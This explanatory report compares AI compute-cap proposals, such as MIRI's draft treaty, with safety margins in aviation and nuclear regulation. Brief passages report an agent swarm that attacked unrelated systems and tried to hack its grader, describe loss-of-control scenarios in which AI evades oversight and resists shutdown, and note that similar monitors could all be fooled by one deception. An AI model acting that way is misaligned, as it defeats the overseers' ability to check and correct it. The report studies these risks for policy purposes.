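# Safety margins in global restrictions on AI: preventing catastrophe reliably at an acceptable cost to innovation, privacy and liberty

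## What is a safety margin, and why would a global restriction on AI need one?

A safety margin is the distance between the limit a rule sets and the level at which people expect serious harm to become possible. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and medicines have used such margins for decades, and proposals to restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worldwide need them too. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superhuman AI with present methods, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, and the total used in training measures the size of a training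 run.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a little below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. A cap of 10^25 would have exempted that model and most others. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the number of models above that line in 2025 at about 30. A cap of 10^23 would have covered much smaller projects, since sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, about what a well-funded university lab owns, can do that much arithmetic in roughly ten weeks.

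Scher and colleagues chose their cap because they expect models below it to be safe with the training methods of 2025, and they want a buffer since methods improve. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and describe the numbers in the draft as guesses.

### Two ways for a limit to be wrong

A *limit* is the level at which a rule forbids an activity or makes it conditional on approval. MIRI's draft has several, including the ban at 10^24 FLOP and a requirement that American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing any run above 10^22. The *danger level* is the true level at which catastrophe becomes possible, and for AI it is unknown. People can only calculate a safety margin from an estimate of the danger level, so a limit that seems to have a wide margin may still be above the true level.

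A *miss* occurs when a restriction allows something that turns out to be catastrophic. *Overreach* occurs when a restriction forbids or burdens something that would have been safe. *Side effects* are the harm a restriction does to other priorities, here chiefly innovation, privacy and liberty. Overreach causes many of them, but even a perfectly placed limit would have some, because inspectors looking for forbidden training runs must also examine permitted ones. Under MIRI's draft, a developer with a run above 10^22 FLOP must show inspectors all of its training data, which the draft acknowledges may include health records and trade secrets.

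This report examines the principle that a restriction should work reliably, with room for error, while harming other priorities as little as possible. These aims conflict when nobody knows the level at which training becomes dangerous. The simplest way to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous training run is to lower the limit, but each reduction also restricts more harmless runs and subjects smaller computers, and more of their owners, to inspection. A more precise rule can sometimes reduce both errors, and MIRI's draft permits exemptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. But drafters still have to decide where to set the limit, however precise they make the rule.

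Supporters of strict limits argue that too little restriction is a worse error than too much, because governments can lift a mistaken ban but nobody can reverse an extinction. Scher and colleagues justify their low cap this way. The reply is that excessive restriction can also kill people, though less visibly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, people will die because of needless delay. Amodei nonetheless wants AI development to slow down, so one can support limits while accepting that a wider margin always does some harm.

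### How developers build a model, and what a rule can reach

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms can supply. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. MIRI builds its treaty around this bottleneck because it considers software much harder to monitor than hardware.

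The developer first uses those chips for *pretraining*. The model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, while an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters (billions of internal numbers) to improve its predictions. *Post-training* follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things. Once people are using the model, its parameters normally stay fixed, but its capabilities may still grow because users can give it tools, better instructions or more time to reason.

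Rules can act at any of these points. A government can make owners register their chips, cap the computation used in a training run, restrict research into more efficient methods, block the release of a model that fails a test, or control who uses it and for what. A regulator that acts late can examine a finished model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they point out that before a model is trained, no one can confidently predict what it will be able to do. A test can reveal a dangerous ability only once the model exists, and governments then have to control every use of it, which is more invasive than controlling its training. Scher and colleagues therefore cap computation as a stand-in for capability.

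Training compute is an incomplete stand-in for capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most planned laws assumed that capability comes from ever larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer while in use. He also saw signs that pretraining was reaching its limits. OpenAI's figures for 2026, discussed below, suggest otherwise, but his warning about the other stages has held up. The main international survey of AI risk found that gains increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. MIRI's draft partly allows for this with a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, but it has no equivalent cap on how long a model may reason in use.

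### The catastrophes in question, and how likely they are

That survey, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), separates malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, from malfunctions, which include loss of control. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, could happen if the systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Amodei describes a small-scale precedent from 2026, the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

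Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. MIRI calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues cite lower estimates from Amodei, who has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, and from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has said 20%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. All these numbers are judgements, because there are no past cases to base them on. The drafters reply that a 10% chance would be enough, since the nuclear industry guards against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

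### Why the restrictions are global, and why the question is pressing now

One country's halt can be ineffective if another country continues. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They therefore insist on a treaty that covers everyone and includes *verification*, the means by which parties check that the others are complying.

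Whether countries would join depends on how they see the danger. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* argues that any government that understood the threat would want a ban for its own survival. A government that regards the threat as speculative has an incentive to refuse, because the limit then looks like a handicap designed by its rivals. When American companies called for a slowdown in 2026, China labelled the idea a "Cold War tactic", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported.

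An overly strict limit also does more harm when it is global. If one country sets its limit too low, others can continue the work and show that it was safe. Under a worldwide ban, nobody produces that evidence, so a needlessly strict limit could stand for a long time.

The question became urgent during 2026 because AI companies came to believe that they were close to automating AI research. In July, 1,134 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). "Pacing" means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The statement did not propose a limit. The number of signatories later reached 1,386, including Amodei and the chief scientists of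 OpenAI and Meta AI. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, added a personal comment that competition would make "margins for error" increasingly small. Ilya Sutskever, another signatory and the head of Safe Superintelligence, cautioned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

Company leaders then went further. In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democracies and finally with authoritarian states. He had thought a pause pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but by 2026 he believed that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have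 to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

### What a margin has to cover

Anyone who chooses that missing number has to allow for ignorance of the danger level, for measurement error and for change over time.

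Ignorance is the hardest to reduce. An engineer can load a beam until it breaks and then set the limit well below that point, but no one can test AI this way when the failure would be a catastrophe that must not happen even once. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no safe experiment could confirm that a model meets that definition. There is also probably no single fixed danger level. In Amodei's account of the swarm, the damage depends on how capable the agents are and how badly their aims diverge from what people want, so one model could be much more dangerous than another of the same size.

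A measurement error occurs when the developer or inspector misjudges where a particular model stands relative to the limit. FLOP are fairly easy to count, though the drafters still had to write a rule to stop developers from lowering their totals by switching to less precise arithmetic. Other measures are less reliable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training stages. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and researchers call its logarithm *loss*. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, object that developers can game it. They write that someone could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and that such a model would predict ordinary text badly without being any safer. Kaplan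 adds that the score does not reflect reinforcement learning at all.

A margin that was adequate on the day of signing shrinks over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that get a more capable model out of the same computing power, has historically cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year. That pace can change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the jump may be smaller on other material. Still, a margin sized for the earlier trend would have run out much sooner than its designers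 planned.

These errors multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that experts believe catastrophe becomes possible at 10^25 FLOP and governments set a cap of 10^24, leaving a tenfold margin. A developer who reports only half of its computation reduces the margin to five, and a year of threefold progress reduces it to less than two. If the experts' estimate was also double the true figure, a run reported at the cap would pass inspection despite being above the danger level.

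## How does aviation set its safety margins, and when does it relax them?

Aircraft designers face milder versions of these errors. They do not know exactly how violent the worst storm will be, how far a part will differ from its drawing or how a pilot will react to an alarm. To allow for these unknowns, regulators require the airframe to withstand a fixed multiple of the largest load expected in service, and they limit the probability of failure for systems such as hydraulics, electronics and flight controls. They have narrowed some margins after collecting evidence that this was safe.

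### Why a wing must carry half as much again

An airliner's *limit load* is the greatest load that engineers expect it to meet in service, for instance in a severe gust. Section 25.303 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Factor of safety*, requires manufacturers to multiply that load by 1.5 to get the *ultimate load*. Under section 25.305 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), the structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending, and the ultimate load for three seconds without breaking. eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards* still listed both sections in July 2026.

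Nobody derived aviation's structural safety factor of 1.5 from theory. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, found no single origin for it. In the early 1920s designers used a factor of nominally 2.0, which they often took as the ratio of the ultimate load to the largest probable load. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tails, and made it a general design requirement in 1934. By then engineers had noticed that aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely, and a much larger factor would have made aircraft too heavy to perform well.

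According to Zipay and colleagues, the factor of 1.5 covers only unexpected loads above the limit, the extra bending they cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analyst assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, weak batches of metal or manufacturing faults, which engineers handle separately through measures such as quality control and statistical allowances for materials. If they used the factor to excuse a bad calculation, less of it would remain for unexpected loads, such as those in a storm. The tenfold margin in the AI example above lacks this protection because it has to cover every kind of error.

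Airliners sometimes exceed the limit load. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces up to five times gravity, and survived. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust that investigators judged "considerably in excess of the design limit".

Manufacturers can also check the factor by breaking an airframe on purpose. In February 2006, Airbus bent the wings of an A380 test specimen until the structure failed. It broke at between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load, according to FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target*. Airbus's head of engineering, Alain Garcia, said that this was within 3% of the target and showed how accurate the company's computer model was. He said the designers had aimed for exactly 1.5 to save weight.

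Garcia expected to make "essentially no modifications" to production aircraft. But Kingsley-Jones reported that Airbus began fitting an interim strengthening package. Airbus then proposed reinforcing strips, which with their bolts would add 30 kg to wings already built, according to a press report reposted in *A380 modification because of the test results*. Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's majority shareholder, told Flight International that Airbus would not repeat the test.

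The best available account of what the regulators accepted is an informal one by PBL (2007), a contributor to a pilots' forum. PBL wrote that Airbus used the failed test to measure the error in its calculations, then redesigned the weak point and calculated that the new structure would hold at least 1.5 times the design load plus that error. If the calculations could be wrong by 0.05, for example, they had to show 1.55. The authorities treated this as equivalent to a second wing test. They were flexible only about how Airbus could prove that it had met the standard, and did not lower the standard itself, even though a wing that breaks at 1.45 is still 45% stronger than the worst expected load requires.

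### Where "one in a billion" comes from

A strength factor is of little use for a computer or a valve, which may stop working without being overloaded. For these, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, sets the permitted probability of a failure according to its consequences. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance, gives the following scale.

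| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduced margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
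| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

Under the rule, the last level is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects the failure during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. A single fault must also never cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left an allowance of one in 10 million for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that it had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

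10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The permitted level depends on these inputs, which were round numbers. An aircraft with 1,000 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at that level, would have a total risk of one in a million per hour from its systems alone, which was the accident rate from all causes when the officials began. The FAA has kept the permitted level because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record, and it warns that the level is not a target for accident rates.

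No manufacturer could confirm such a probability by test flights, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead combine the probabilities of more common faults, which they can measure. Suppose the main system fails once in a million hours, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed. If the two faults are independent, both systems will have failed about once in a billion hours.

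Multiplying the failure probabilities of a system and its backup gives the wrong answer if one event can disable both, such as a fire, a burst tyre or an error in shared software. The FAA therefore asks for separate studies of common causes and does not accept the calculation alone as sufficient evidence. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the rule.

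Accidents also exposed a weakness in how the rules treated hidden faults. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledged that, until that year, the rules did not prevent approval of an aircraft in which an undetected fault and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Where a designer cannot practically eliminate such a combination, two limits now apply. The hidden faults that could combine with any one active failure must have a total probability below one in 1,000, and once a hidden fault is present, the chance of a catastrophe must be no more than about one in 100,000 per hour.

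### The Boeing 737 MAX: a margin on paper

These margins depend on classifying the severity of each failure correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". The ban on single points of failure applies only to catastrophic failures, so MCAS could act on the reading of one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. During development, Boeing raised the furthest MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the classification.

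The classification rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, counter it with the trim switches and, if it continued, cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the real emergencies, the crews faced a vibrating control column and conflicting warnings about speed and altitude, while MCAS kept reactivating after they corrected it. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

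The crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 killed 346 people. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would respond late, the failure would have belonged in the bottom row, and the design would have broken the single-failure rule. The design lacked a margin from the start because Boeing relied on an untested assumption about how crews would respond instead of a second sensor.

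Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide within days of the second crash. When the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared two sensors, activated only once per event and could no longer overpower the pilot's controls. Congress then ordered changes to certification. The FAA now asks manufacturers to document failure modes and pilot response times clearly, and to verify that crews will recognise a warning and have time to act. But it still considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew error. If a warning seems recognisable and the workload is not excessive, an analyst may assume that the pilots will respond correctly.

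### How evidence can narrow a margin

The FAA expects designers of novel systems to add conservatism when they lack data, and lets them remove some of it later. If a part has performed well in service, for instance, an airline may be able to inspect it less often.

Structural margins can vary with evidence too. Some aircraft have systems that reduce the load on the wings in a gust. Under a rule that took effect in September 2024, the safety factor the wing must have if such a system fails depends on how probable the failure is, so a rare failure may justify a factor below 1.5. If the factor drops below 1.25, the crew must receive a warning. The FAA had first proposed simpler criteria that were stricter in some cases. It dropped them after manufacturers objected to having to meet different American and European rules, and because requirements like those it adopted had given satisfactory safety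 for more than twenty years.

**Twin-engine flights over oceans.** From 1953, American rules generally required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. The rule dated from the era of piston engines, which failed far more often than jets. In 1985 the FAA began allowing 120 minutes under a programme called ETOPS (now short for "extended operations"), and in 1988 it allowed 180. By 2014 regulators had approved the Boeing 787 for 330 minutes and the Airbus A350 for 370.

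Manufacturers and airlines had to qualify for each extension. The American design standard for 120 minutes eventually allowed 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, if the manufacturer had a plan to reduce the rate to 0.02. The limit was 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 for anything longer. Airlines also needed suitable diversion airports, stricter maintenance, and enough fire protection and electrical power to last a whole diversion.

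Regulators permitted longer diversions while the estimated risk of losing both engines fell. Let *r* be the chance per hour that a given engine stops, and *T* the hours needed to reach an airport on the other. If failures are independent and the aircraft is always at its maximum distance from an airport, the chance of losing both engines is roughly 2*r* × *rT* per flight hour. That is ten in a billion at 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and a two-hour diversion, 2.4 in a billion at 0.02 shutdowns and three hours, and about 1.1 in a billion at 0.01 shutdowns and five and a half hours.

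Airlines gained more direct routes and could replace three- and four-engine jets that burned more fuel. No twin-engine airliner is known to have crashed on an ETOPS flight because both engines failed independently. But a single cause can disable both engines, so independence is again the weak assumption. In August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic after a maintenance error caused a fuel leak and the crew pumped fuel toward it. The crew glided the plane to the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived.

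**Less height between aircraft.** For decades controllers kept aircraft 2,000 feet apart vertically above 29,000 feet, twice the distance they used lower down. Altimeters work from air pressure, which changes less per foot in thin air, so their errors are larger there. As instruments improved, the International Civil Aviation Organization considered halving the distance. Collisions are far too rare to judge the risk by counting them, so researchers measured how far aircraft strayed from their assigned heights and calculated how often two would overlap.

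They compared the answer with a *target level of safety*, a maximum acceptable risk chosen in advance. The target was 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours for errors in height-keeping equipment, and it became five for all causes of lost vertical separation. Aircraft needed two independent altitude-measuring systems, an automatic height-holding device and an altitude alert. The average altimeter error for each aircraft type could not exceed 80 feet. Monitoring continued after approval so that regulators could find aircraft whose instruments had drifted.

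The reduced distance came into use over the North Atlantic in 1997, in Europe in 2002 and in the United States in 2005. It created six additional cruising levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, which eased congestion and let more aircraft fly at heights where they burn less fuel. The equipment has generally met its target, but total risk has at times exceeded the target in some regions, mainly because crews or controllers made mistakes that put aircraft at the wrong level. Collisions over Germany in 2002 and Brazil in 2006 killed 225 people in airspace that used the reduced distance. Both pairs of aircraft had been flying at the same level, so a 2,000-foot rule would not have kept them apart.

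### Which of these advantages AI has

Aviation could relax these rules because it had many flights to learn from. AI companies also have extensive experience with models in use, but each new generation is more like a new aircraft type than another flight of an old one, so one model's good record is weaker evidence about a successor with new abilities.

Developers can repeat tests on a finished AI model, as engineers can on a wing. But Airbus found the strength of its wing by testing it until it broke, and developers cannot safely find the level at which AI becomes dangerous that way.

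Engineers can also use known physics to estimate danger from measurements. Airbus's model predicted the strength of the A380's wing to within 3%, and geometry relates altimeter errors to the chance of a collision. No comparable formula relates a FLOP count or a test score to the chance of losing control of an AI system. That is a strong reason to use a margin wider than 1.5 for AI, though it does not determine how wide.

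The 737 MAX crashes left regulators, manufacturers and other passengers alive to correct the mistake. Some AI failures would also leave people able to correct them, and incidents like the agent swarm of 2026 could serve as warnings, as engine shutdowns do in aviation, but an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

Opponents of those limits can argue that regulators relaxed the ETOPS rule because airlines kept flying and producing data, which a ban on training would partly prevent. But airlines gathered much of that data within the old 60-minute limit, and regulators can learn a good deal about engine failures 150 minutes from an airport by studying failures at 50 minutes. The same approach would work for AI only if models below a limit fail in the same ways as models above it. If the dangerous abilities appear only above the limit, years of safe operation below it would be little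 help in deciding where to set it.

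## How do nuclear regulators set margins for reactors and for weapons material?

Meltdowns are too rare for nuclear regulators to learn from them the way aviation regulators learn from engine shutdowns, and a single accident can force more than 100,000 people from their homes. Regulators therefore set reactor margins largely through calculations and laboratory tests of reactor parts, and they require several barriers in case the calculations are wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects nuclear plants around the world for missing weapons material, and these inspections are the closest precedent for a global limit on AI.

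### Three barriers, and one of them in detail

*Defence in depth* means using several separate barriers, so that no single failure leads to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes three barriers between a reactor's fuel and the outside world. Metal cladding surrounds the uranium, a sealed steel system holds the clad fuel and its cooling water, and a containment building encloses that system. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow from the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted. The first two barriers had failed, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

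The rule for cladding, a thin tube of zirconium alloy, shows how regulators choose a margin for one barrier. If a pipe breaks and the fuel overheats, steam reacts with the zirconium, which makes the tube brittle and gives off hydrogen and more heat. The reaction speeds up as the metal gets hotter, so at high enough temperatures it can sustain itself. When cold water returns, a brittle tube may shatter, and the fragments can block the flow of water to the rest of the core.

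eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* requires a plant's owner to calculate how well the emergency cooling would work after such a break. The calculated temperature of the cladding may not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), and oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness. The alloy melts more than 1,000 °F above that limit, but the safety margin is smaller because cladding becomes dangerous when it turns brittle, well before it melts. An interim rule in 1971 allowed 2,300 °F. Regulators lowered the limit in 1973, after researchers crushed rings of oxidised cladding and found that those heated above about 2,200 °F became brittle with less oxidation than those heated to lower temperatures.

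Most of the margin is built into the calculation. Under the original method, engineers must assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for instrument error, and that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard formula predicts. Since 1988, owners have been allowed to use realistic assumptions instead if they calculate the uncertainty and show a high probability of staying below the limit, for which the NRC accepts 95% in its guidance.

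Better measurement can also reduce the margin a plant needs. In 2000 the NRC let owners with more accurate flow meters assume a measurement error smaller than the usual 2%, and many then raised their plants' output by nearly that amount without any change to the temperature limit.

*Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) explains that regulators adopted both cladding limits as substitutes for what they really wanted, a core that keeps a shape water can cool. Such substitutes can become outdated. Researchers found that cladding absorbs hydrogen during years of normal use and can then turn brittle before oxidation reaches 17%. The NRC proposed new limits to deal with this in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), but the old rule was still in force in July 2026. Meanwhile, the industry wants to leave fuel in reactors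 for longer.

Critics have pressed the NRC both to tighten its limits and to loosen them. In *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, the NRC rejected two petitions from a man who argued that experiments on bundles of fuel rods undermined the rules. In 2022 Ralph Meyer asked the NRC to drop the temperature and oxidation limits. If regulators need more than a decade to revise a stand-in as well studied as this one, a treaty's cap on training computation could easily fall behind AI methods, which change much faster than reactor fuel.

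### How safe is safe enough?

Separately from its temperature limits, the NRC has safety goals for how much risk the public should bear. It issued draft goals in 1983 and final ones in 1986. The first is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death. The second is that running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer in the area. Many companies had argued for 1%. The goals are policy and not directly binding, but they have influenced decisions such as whether to make owners improve existing plants.

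Accidents of all kinds killed about five in 10,000 Americans a year when the NRC set the goals, so the first allows a risk of about one in two million a year. Since nobody can measure such a small risk, NRC staff use two subsidiary figures that engineers can calculate for each plant. Serious damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before the neighbours can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 years. If such a release would kill a given neighbour 5% of the time, the yearly risk is

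10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

which is one in two million.

These calculations are much less certain than they appear. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the industry, compared two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that one was about 13 times more likely than the other to have an accident, but after recalculation the ratio fell to two. The group also found that a backup shutdown system at plants designed by General Electric had performed much worse than the risk studies assumed.

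The historical record is also worse than the core-damage figure. Five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because the reactors differed in design, only one was American, and three melted down in the same accident, at Fukushima in Japan.

### How a single wave defeated the backups

As in aviation, engineers get such low figures by multiplying the chances of separate failures. Take three barriers that each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, all of them fail together

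0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in a thousand. Now suppose that one in ten of each barrier's failures comes from an event that destroys the other two as well. That event happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, so the true risk is at least ten times the calculated one. Adding a fourth barrier would hardly help if the same event could destroy it.

This is a *common-cause failure*. American regulators had a warning in 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to sealing foam. Cables for the main and backup systems ran close together, so the fire burned both sets and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling. The NRC later required owners to separate such cables or protect them from fire.

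The Fukushima Daiichi plant had 13 emergency diesel generators. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), originally designed it for a tsunami of 3.1 metres and had raised the figure to about 6 metres by 2009. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down and the generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres at the plant, where the ground was only 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled 12 of the 13 generators, along with much of the switchgear and some of the batteries. Operators could not keep the fuel cool, and three cores melted over the next few days.

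TEPCO had evidence that its margin was too small. In 2008 its engineers calculated from a government earthquake assessment that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked for more study and did not build new defences in time. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and was hit by waves about 13 metres high. Its builders had placed it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. TEPCO could also have built higher at little cost, because its site was originally a bluff about 35 metres high. It cut the bluff down, partly to make pumping seawater easier.

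After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators where a disaster would be unlikely to destroy them, and the industry stores more in Memphis and Phoenix. This equipment differs from the main systems and is kept away from them, so regulators don't need to predict exactly which disaster will come. AI developers who rely on several monitoring systems also face the risk that all of them will fail from one cause. If the monitors are all built on similar models, one kind of deception might get past every one of them.

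The accident also exposed a gap in the American safety goals by showing that a restriction can meet its numerical target and still fail to prevent most of the harm people care about. Radiation at Fukushima caused no sudden deaths, so the accident would not have breached the first goal. Yet more than 150,000 people left their homes, and local authorities attribute over 2,000 deaths to the aftermath, largely to the strain of evacuation.

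After the Fukushima accident, Japan closed its other reactors and power companies burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident.

### What reactor safety costs

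Opponents of strict limits on AI often cite nuclear power as a technology that regulators made too expensive to use. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that tightening regulation had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of an American plant. He reported that during the 1970s new requirements raised the amount of steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41%, concrete by 27% and piping by 50%. Owners often had to change plants already under construction while paying interest on their construction loans.

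Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke down five decades of American nuclear construction costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. They attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors, such as engineering work and supervision of labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Productivity at recent building sites was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

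The two accounts overlap, because regulation can increase soft costs. If inspectors require more paperwork for each weld, a company needs more engineers and supervisors, and workers spend more time waiting. An analyst can attribute that expense to safety rules or to poor management, and the share of costs blamed on regulators depends heavily on the choice. International comparison suggests that American methods were at least part of the problem. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that costs rose much less in many other countries and fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors one after another. Their figures leave out interest during construction, so they understate the cost of delays.

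If the rules did prevent plants from being built, the harm was large. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by 2009, mostly by replacing coal. We don't know how many more deaths a cheaper nuclear industry would have prevented, but even a modest fraction of 1.8 million would exceed the death toll of every reactor accident so far. This is the strongest evidence from nuclear power that overly strict rules can kill many people. The argument applies only partly to AI, because a reactor accident cannot cause human extinction.

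### The fight over "as low as reasonably achievable"

American radiation rules set fixed dose limits and require a further margin below them. Workers may receive up to 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year, and members of the public up to 0.1 rem a year from a licensed facility. The average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. Operators must also keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that ALARA rests on the *linear no-threshold* model, in which cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. If that model is right, there is no threshold below which radiation is safe, and every reduction in dose lowers the risk.

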